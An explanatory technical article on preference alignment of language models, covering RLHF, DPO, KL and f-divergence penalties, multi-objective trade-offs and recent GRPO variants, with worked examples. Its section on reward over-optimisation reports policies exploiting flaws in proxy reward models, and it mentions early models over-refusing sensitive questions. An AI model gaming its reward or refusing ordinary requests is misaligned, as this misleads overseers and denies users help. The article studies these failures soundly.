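# Multi-objective and divergence-regularised preference alignment of language models

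## How preference training works, and where it can be changed

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers. After that, they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. The standard method turns these comparisons into a single numerical reward and trains the model to increase it, while a penalty based on KL divergence keeps the model close to its starting point. A single reward hides conflicts among the things people want from an answer, such as being useful and not helping anyone do harm, so multi-objective methods split it up. The penalty often fails to stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward, which divergence-regularised methods try to address by changing the penalty.

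### Tokens, policies and preference pairs

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks the next one. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

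If the three tokens of a refusal have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the refusal's probability is their product, 0.2. For an answer of several hundred tokens the product is tiny, so in practice people use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy, written $\pi$. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy before preference training.

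A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a rater's verdict: $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost. Raters are inconsistent, so turning verdicts into scores takes some assumption about how people choose. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that

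$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to every response to the same prompt changes no prediction at all.

This strong assumption rules out preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical critique of the standard recipe, acknowledges this limitation but still uses the model. The model also represents two raters with firmly opposite tastes in the same way as one rater who cannot decide.

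A reward model is a network that estimates $r$ from preference pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project that set the pattern for much later work, took a fine-tuned language model, added a layer that outputs one number, and trained it to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's.

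### The standard objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fits a reward model in this way and then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL term is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ moves probability onto responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

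The best policy has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, spell it out. Take one prompt and divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

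The right-hand side is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the minimum is where the KL term is zero, which happens only at $\pi=\pi^*$.

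Optimal preference training therefore multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. The formula is impractical to compute directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible text, so RLHF approaches the answer by reinforcement learning. Early work most often used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and shifts the policy in small steps towards those that scored well.

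### A running example

The sum is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses. Suppose someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the model can answer fully (A), answer cautiously and leave out detail (B), or refuse (C). The bottom two rows of the table are calculated from the formula for $\pi^*$ with $\beta=1$.

| | A: full answer | B: cautious answer | C: refusal |
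|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmlessness reward | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| After training for helpfulness alone | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| After training for harmlessness alone | 0.150 | 0.405 | 0.445 |

For helpfulness, the unscaled weights are $0.5e^2=3.695$, $0.3e=0.815$ and $0.2$. They sum to $Z=4.710$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the row in the table. Average helpfulness rises from 1.30 under the reference model to 1.74, at a KL of 0.19, while average harmlessness drops from 0.85 to 0.34. Training for harmlessness alone raises harmlessness to 1.50 and lowers helpfulness to 0.71, at a KL of 0.30.

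The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta=10$, training for helpfulness raises the probability of the full answer only from 0.5 to 0.53, whereas with $\beta=0.1$ the probability rises above 0.9999.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reads the same formula backwards. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms of the expression for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

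$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The incomputable $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same number for both. In the subtraction it vanishes. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs. Write $s(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The loss is then

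$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

In the running example, the policy trained on helpfulness has log-ratios of new to old probability of 0.450 for A, −0.550 for B and −1.550 for C. Each is below the true reward by 1.550, which is $\log 4.710$. This offset cancels when A is compared with B, so the gap between their log-ratios is exactly 1, the same as the gap between their true rewards. A developer who minimises this loss therefore trains a reward model and a language model at once, without sampling or reinforcement learning.

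Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks once the policy ranks the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. On a film-review task, it reached higher reward than PPO at every level of KL. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's.

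*Beyond RLHF* describes RLHF outperforming DPO as a common finding, and one of its explanations is that the DPO loss has no explicit penalty term. The derivation holds if the policy matches the true preference probabilities, for example the 73% of raters who would choose A over B for helpfulness. But a real dataset may contain only one judgement on that pair. If that judgement favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between A and B grows without limit. If the refusal C appears in no pair, the loss does not directly constrain C.

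The same paper criticises the RLHF objective itself. In ordinary statistics, a regulariser has less influence as data accumulate. In RLHF, letting $\beta$ go to zero leaves a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer, while keeping it positive stops the policy from fully matching what the data support, however much data there is. Either result is a problem if the only purpose of $\beta$ is to compensate for missing data. But one of the two purposes that Stiennon and colleagues give, keeping answers varied, would still apply with infinite data, so a developer could reasonably want to keep $\beta$ above zero permanently.

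### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates human preferences, so optimising a policy too far against it eventually lowers true quality, a problem called reward over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers with progressively weaker penalties. Human judges at first rated the summaries higher as the penalty weakened, but the ratings then fell, and at the weakest penalties the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. Their reward models also favoured some improvements less often than people did. When a human editor improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model they analysed preferred the edited version 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

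Human judgements are too expensive for mapping the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and the gold model then scored what came of optimising the proxies. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL, they found that the gold reward followed

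$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\quad\text{for best-of-}N,\qquad R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. Best-of-$N$ is the simplest optimiser there is: sample $N$ responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at the starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using values of $N$ up to 1,000 and then checked it at 60,000, which makes it a proper prediction.

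The problem persists without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell in the same way for DPO and its relatives. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a plain quadratic in $d$, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

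Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link how far a policy can usefully be optimised to the amount of preference data. In a simplified model where rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, they prove that the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ is at most $\sqrt{\min\{K,\log M\}}$, up to constants. Budget beyond about $\log M$ is therefore useless or harmful, and more data help very slowly: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Experiments over that range, again with a gold reward model, agreed with the theory. For the smallest proxy, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence that gains grow very slowly with data than that they follow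 a square root of the logarithm. The experiments used best-of-$N$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, and nobody has yet repeated them with human raters or a fully trained policy.

All this suggests that KL distance is the right thing to control, but the KL penalty may not be a useful way to control it. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic set the coefficient to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and remarked that the penalty might be unnecessary.

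### Several objectives at once

The loss of harmlessness in the running example is a different failure. The helpfulness reward was sound, but helpfulness was not the only thing that mattered. Bai and colleagues encountered both failures together. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, and some early policies answered any remotely sensitive question by telling the user to seek professional help. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and shifted the mix of training prompts to compensate.

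A more deliberate way to balance the objectives is to assign them objective weights $w_1, w_2,\dots$, which are non-negative and sum to one. The policy then trains on the combined reward $r_w=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots$ In the example, equal weights give combined rewards of 1, 1.25 and 1, and the resulting policy is (0.461, 0.355, 0.184). This is close to the reference model because the pushes towards A and C cancel. The weights mean little unless the rewards share a scale, because doubling every harmlessness score would shift the balance just as changing the weights does.

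Researchers compare methods by the whole range of trade-offs they offer, because no choice of weights is correct in itself. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Tossing a coin between the full answer and the refusal gives an average of 1 for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Always giving the cautious answer gives the same helpfulness but raises harmlessness to 1.5, so the coin toss is off the front. In this example, the front consists of mixtures of the cautious answer with either the full answer or the refusal.

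A policy trained under a penalty stops short of it. With equal weights and $\beta=1$ the averages are 1.28 and 0.90, whereas a policy that gave A 28% of the time and B the rest would reach 1.28 and 1.08, at a much larger KL. The fronts in experimental papers are therefore fronts of the models that somebody trained, at some particular strength of penalty, and a method can appear to push the front outwards merely by drifting further. (Papers often reduce a front to one number, the hypervolume, which measures the area or volume of outcomes it dominates.)

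### The data behind the comparisons

Four datasets recur in this research. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, collected by Bai and colleagues, holds roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data show what to avoid but seldom include a good reply to a bad request. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has people rank the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, with 361,903 comparisons for each, which suits multi-objective work. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses 10,000 BeaverTails examples and, for some experiments, relabels them with the reward models that came with the dataset, so that the "true" reward is known. Reddit TL;DR, in the version of Stiennon and colleagues, pairs 123,169 forum posts with short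 summaries and adds 64,832 human comparisons. IMDB, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, contains 50,000 labelled film reviews but no preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had a model continue the openings of reviews and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive continuation, which again gives an exact reward to measure against. The human labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and the BeaverTails raters agreed with one another 62% of the time on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness. For TL;DR, where OpenAI trained and monitored its labellers closely, labellers and researchers agreed 77% of the time. Given this noise, a gap of two or three points between methods on HH-RLHF or BeaverTails deserves little weight.

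### Four places to change the recipe

The KL penalty is the most obvious part to change. KL belongs to a large family of measures of difference between distributions, the f-divergences, and choosing another member gives a different formula for $\pi^*$. Under KL, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ grows exponentially with the reward, so a response that the reward model overrates by a few points can receive most of the policy's probability. A divergence that penalises large increases in probability more heavily would reduce this effect.

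The granularity of the signal can also be changed. The recipe above gives one reward for the whole response, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists most existing methods as working at that level. If one sentence spoils a long answer, the low reward counts against every token in the answer. Since the probability a policy gives a response is a product over tokens, a method can also apply the reward or the penalty to individual tokens.

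Developers can also choose when to intervene. The formula for $\pi^*$ holds whether they train the reweighting into the model or apply it during decoding, when the model generates text. Training fixes $\beta$ and the objective weights in advance and adds no computation afterwards. If developers intervene at decoding instead, they can adjust these values for each request, but every request then takes more computation. Best-of-$N$ is the crude version of decoding-time intervention and generates $N$ full responses per prompt.

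The last question is whose preferences count. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary DPO assumes all raters want the same thing and so tends to favour the majority. Suppose half the raters in the running example judge by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and that 88% of the helpfulness raters prefer the full answer while 88% of the harmlessness raters prefer the refusal. The pooled verdicts split evenly, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them gives the two responses the same reward, even though few raters in either group are indifferent.

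## Changing the divergence penalty in direct preference optimisation (f-DPO)

Every f-divergence, KL included, takes the ratio $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for each response, passes it through a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and averages the result over the reference model's responses:

$$D_f(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[f\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

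Setting $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, known as reverse KL. Setting $f(u)=-\log u$ swaps the arguments and gives forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed how to train on preference pairs under a range of these penalties, still without a reward model, and called the method f-DPO. They wanted to preserve the variety of a model's answers, which often falls after RLHF, and suspected that reverse KL was causing the drop.

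| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $f'(u)$ | $f'$ at $u=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | $\log u+1$ | undefined |
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $-1/u$ | undefined |
| Jensen-Shannon | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | undefined |
| α-divergence, $0<\alpha<1$ | $\frac{u^{1-\alpha}-(1-\alpha)u-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | $\frac{1-u^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$ | undefined |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $2(u-1)$ | $-2$ |
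| Total variation | $\frac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $\frac12$ above 1, $-\frac12$ below | $-\frac12$ |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it treats them symmetrically. The α-divergences run from reverse KL, as α approaches 0, to forward KL, as α approaches 1. These divergences are not all on the same scale. For small changes in probability, Jensen-Shannon in this form penalises drift half as strongly as forward or reverse KL at the same β.

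### From the penalty to a loss

The derivation follows DPO's, with one extra difficulty. For a given prompt, the policy should maximise $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\beta D_f$ while its probabilities sum to one and none is negative. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the first constraint and a multiplier $\mu(y)\ge 0$ to each response's non-negativity constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero then gives

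$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\lambda-\mu(y)$$

Every response to the prompt shares the same $\lambda$, so it cancels just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did in DPO. The $\mu(y)$ terms differ between responses and would not cancel. But complementary slackness, a standard condition for an optimum, requires $\mu(y)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)=0$, so $\mu(y)$ can be positive only if $y$ has zero probability under $\pi^*$.

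That is why the behaviour of $f'$ at zero matters. In the first four rows of the table, $f'$ falls without limit as $u$ approaches zero. If a response had no probability at all, giving it the first sliver back would cut the penalty at an unlimited rate, so the best policy never removes a response completely. Every $\mu(y)$ is then zero, and the f-DPO loss follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

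For reverse KL the extra 1 in $f'$ cancels and this is ordinary DPO.

Chi-squared fails the test because its slope at zero is only −2. Take the running example, train for helpfulness under a chi-squared penalty, and set β to 0.5. The best policy is (0.8125, 0.1875, 0), with the refusal gone altogether. Reading rewards back through $f'$ now gives a gap of 1.625 between the full answer and the refusal, when the true gap is 2. It would still give 1.625 if the refusal's reward were −10. Total variation fails more badly, since its $f'$ takes only two values and the implied gap between two responses can only be zero or β. (χPO, a later method, gets around the problem by adding a KL term to chi-squared. The same condition on $f'$ also matters in MOD, which combines separately trained models during decoding.)

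The main text of Wang and colleagues contains a slip here. It writes the best policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times the inverse of $f'$ at $r/\beta$, divided by a normalising constant, which is right only for reverse KL. Under forward KL that formula divides by the reward, and the refusal's reward is zero. The proof in their appendix has the correct version, with $\lambda$ inside the inverse:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

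For forward KL this becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\beta/(\lambda-r)$. The probabilities must sum to one, which determines $\lambda$. In the running example with β = 1, $\lambda$ is about 2.67.

| Training for helpfulness | A: full answer | B: cautious answer | C: refusal | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.30 |
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1.74 |
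| Jensen-Shannon, β = 2 | 0.768 | 0.174 | 0.057 | 1.71 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.746 | 0.180 | 0.075 | 1.67 |
| Reverse KL, β = 1.3 | 0.733 | 0.204 | 0.063 | 1.67 |

Forward KL leaves the refusal with a share of 0.075, against 0.042 under reverse KL. Much of that difference comes from weaker optimisation. In the last row, a higher β gives reverse KL the same average helpfulness as forward KL, and the refusal's share rises to 0.063, which closes nearly two-thirds of the gap. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, follows a similar pattern. It is 0.63 for reverse KL at β = 1, 0.72 for forward KL, and 0.73 for reverse KL at β = 1.3, so forward KL has no entropy advantage here at equal helpfulness.

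The two penalties differ far more in how they treat very bad answers. If the refusal's reward were −10, its probability would be about 0.0002% under reverse KL and 1.6% under forward KL. As the reward gap grows, an answer's probability falls exponentially under reverse KL, but only roughly in inverse proportion to the gap under forward KL. A developer who uses forward KL to keep unusual answers will therefore also keep some terrible ones.

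### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues first compared f-DPO with PPO under the same penalties on the IMDB film-review task, using GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019. At a given divergence, f-DPO reached higher reward, even though PPO had access to the true reward during training. PPO also became unstable when they subtracted a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty from the reward, because those penalties grow much faster than reverse KL as a response's probability falls. Moving the penalty into a separate loss term helped. Among the f-DPO models, the one trained with reverse KL had the lowest entropy and the one trained with forward KL had the highest.

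They then trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on HH-RLHF. Accuracy in the table below is the share of test pairs that a model's implied rewards rank in the same order as the human rater did, so guessing would score 50%. The final column, calculated from the loss, gives the factor by which the rejected response's probability must fall to create an implied reward gap of 2. It assumes that β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, and that the preferred response's probability has not changed.

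| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Fall needed for a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 485 million |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 970 million |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 656 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 121 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 48 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 21 |

For a 200-token answer, a factor of 485 million takes a cut of only about 10% in each token's probability. Forward KL needs a cut of about 1.5%, so a very small change in the policy is enough to satisfy its loss. This would explain both its high entropy and its accuracy close to guessing. Jensen-Shannon is close to reverse KL because its $f'$ also behaves like a logarithm near zero.

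All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL differ by one pair, and α = 0.3 and α = 0.5, which are oddly ordered, differ by five. The 33-pair drop from reverse to forward KL is large enough to take seriously.

A later rerun supports the idea that forward KL mostly trains the model less. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained the same size of Pythia model on the same data, with β at 0.1 for every method, and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those that human raters had preferred. The model won 33.5% of the time before preference training, 34.5% after training with forward KL and 48.5% after ordinary DPO. Its entropy was 3.51 before preference training, 3.35 with forward KL and 2.80 with DPO, though the two papers' entropy figures are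 on different scales. A fair test of variety would tune β separately for each divergence and compare models of equal quality.

Jensen-Shannon is the more promising alternative, though the evidence is limited. Wang and colleagues found that Jensen-Shannon, despite its slightly lower accuracy, beat reverse KL when GPT-4 judged responses to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Kim and colleagues also measured a higher win rate for Jensen-Shannon, 52.0% against 48.5%, but they used 100 prompts, so the sampling error is around five percentage points. Their Jensen-Shannon model had lower entropy than DPO, which is the opposite of the earlier ordering.

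The last experiment by Wang and colleagues concerned calibration. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy. They proved that moving from policy $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$ can add only so much error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(\pi_1)-\mathrm{ECE}(\pi_2)\le\mathbb{E}_x\left[2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)}\right]$$

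On HH-RLHF, calibration error grew during training and larger values of β kept it lower, which is consistent with the theorem. The bound is of little practical use, though, because calibration error cannot exceed 1 and the bound passes 1 at a KL of 0.125. The running example, with a KL of 0.19, is already above that threshold.

### Forward and reverse KL in reasoning

Interest in the choice of divergence revived with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and database queries. The standard algorithm for these problems is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Researchers measure the variety of a model's answers by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. GRPO often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for larger k.

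In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame reverse KL, or the absence of any penalty, and propose a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves go into one set, with a correct answer from the original model stored for each, and the remaining, harder problems go into another. The model then trains on the hard problems with no penalty. On the problems it could already solve, it trains only on a penalty for drifting from the original model, either forward KL or Jensen-Shannon. Since forward KL averages over the original model's responses, the forward KL version amounts to training on the stored answers.

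For Llama-3.1-8B trained to write database queries, pass@16 on Bird, the benchmark it trained for, was 71.6% with forward KL and 71.8% with reverse KL. Forward KL did better on benchmarks the model had not trained for. On Spider, a different query benchmark, the score fell from 93.2% before training to 85.7% with forward KL and 80.6% with reverse KL. The average across six mathematics benchmarks, unrelated to the training data, was 60.4% before training, 61.0% after forward KL and 48.5% after reverse KL. The direction of the KL may not explain all of this difference, because DPH-RL applies its penalty only to problems the model has mastered, while the reverse KL baseline appears to apply the conventional penalty to every problem. When Li and colleagues used every problem for both the reward and the penalty, with Jensen-Shannon, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6% and single-answer accuracy fell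 below GRPO's, so where the penalty applies clearly matters a good deal.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their method, FRPO, starts from a problem with how GRPO usually handles the penalty. Developers tend to charge each token for its own drift, but an early token also changes everything that comes after it, including the drift of later tokens. FRPO therefore charges each token for all the drift from that point onwards. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and its group's rewards have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the training signal for token $t$ is

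$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-m}{s}-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_{i,j}\mid x,y_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j}\mid x,y_{i,<j})}$$

When Yao and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward before normalising, training collapsed for all three models they tried. On a 30-billion-parameter model, FRPO itself, which uses reverse KL, reached a pass@16 of 63.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 53.1% for GRPO without a penalty, and it kept entropy higher. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the conventional token penalty scored 46.5% on the same test and FRPO scored 41.1%.

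In a direct comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, reverse KL outperformed forward KL. With one common estimator of the penalty, its pass@16 was higher on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%). Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. The result conflicts with DPH-RL, because more varied answers are supposed to raise pass@16.

The disagreement may come from how each team estimated forward KL. DPH-RL uses answers stored from the reference model, so an answer that the policy has stopped giving still counts towards the penalty. FRPO estimates the penalty from the policy's current answers, which never include an answer it has abandoned. Answers it has nearly abandoned occasionally produce enormous penalties, much like the ones that destabilised PPO in the work of Wang and colleagues. Neither paper tests this explanation, and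 the two also use different models and tasks.

Another 2026 method, DAR, changes the reference point and keeps reverse KL. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise drift both from the initial model $\pi_0$ and from the current policy $\pi_t$, which is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{blend}}\propto\pi_0^{\,a}\,\pi_t^{\,1-a}$$

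As training improves $\pi_t$, the blend changes too, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. DAR then samples answers from the current policy and fine-tunes on them, giving more weight to answers with high reward and less to those that are unlikely under the initial model. Across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, its answers beat the initial model's 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. AI models both provided the training feedback and judged the answers. Setting $a$ to zero, which drops the initial model entirely, led to needlessly long answers, 8% of which never ended properly. He et al. call their penalties "forward KL", but the policy is the first argument in the formula, so in the usual terminology they are reverse KL. The results show that a reverse KL penalty can work well, but He et al. did not compare the two directions, so forward KL might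 or might not work better.

### Is reverse KL to blame for lost variety?

The usual argument is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", which Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explain clearly in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. When a policy is trained to match a target distribution, reverse KL heavily penalises answers that the target excludes but only lightly penalises missing some of the answers it includes, so an imperfect policy tends to concentrate on a few. Forward KL penalises omissions more and excluded answers less. Their target removes the original model's incorrect answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. They trained towards it with α-divergences on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Settings near reverse KL did best on a single attempt, while those near forward KL solved the most theorems within 256 attempts.

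This is good evidence that the divergence matters when a policy is fitted to a target it cannot match exactly. In RLHF and f-DPO, however, the penalty helps determine the target itself. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same reward by the same factor, whichever $f$ the developer chooses. The best policies under reverse and forward KL therefore both keep equally good answers in their original proportions.

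With right-or-wrong rewards, each prompt has just two multipliers, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones, so for any given prompt forward KL at one value of β has exactly the same best policy as reverse KL at another. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the best policy under reverse KL approaches their variety-preserving target as β goes to zero. If a model trained with reverse KL ends up with one style of solution, the cause must be how training approaches the optimum, for instance which correct answers appear early and get reinforced. A forward KL penalty on stored answers may well help with that, as DPH-RL suggests, even if reverse KL is not the underlying cause.

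### Keeping the optimum and changing the loss

Kim and colleagues object to f-DPO because it changes the optimum itself. In the running example, reverse KL multiplies the odds of the full answer against the refusal by 7.4 and forward KL multiplies them by 4.0, from the same raters and the same β. Two f-DPO models therefore differ both in what they are aiming for and in how the loss gets them there, and a comparison of their scores cannot separate the two. (The paper repeats the normalisation slip in the formula for the f-DPO optimum, but the objection does not depend on it.)

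Their alternative, Bregman preference optimisation or BPO, leaves DPO's optimum alone. It starts from the ratio

$$R=\left[\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]^{\beta}$$

which under the best DPO policy equals the odds that a rater would prefer $y_l$. For the full answer against the refusal, that is 0.12/0.88, or about 0.135. BPO trains $R$ to match those odds, and measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function $h$ and its straight-line approximation. The true odds are unknown, but they drop out of the calculation and leave a loss that needs only preference pairs:

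$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[h'(R)\,R-h(R)-h'(1/R)\right]$$

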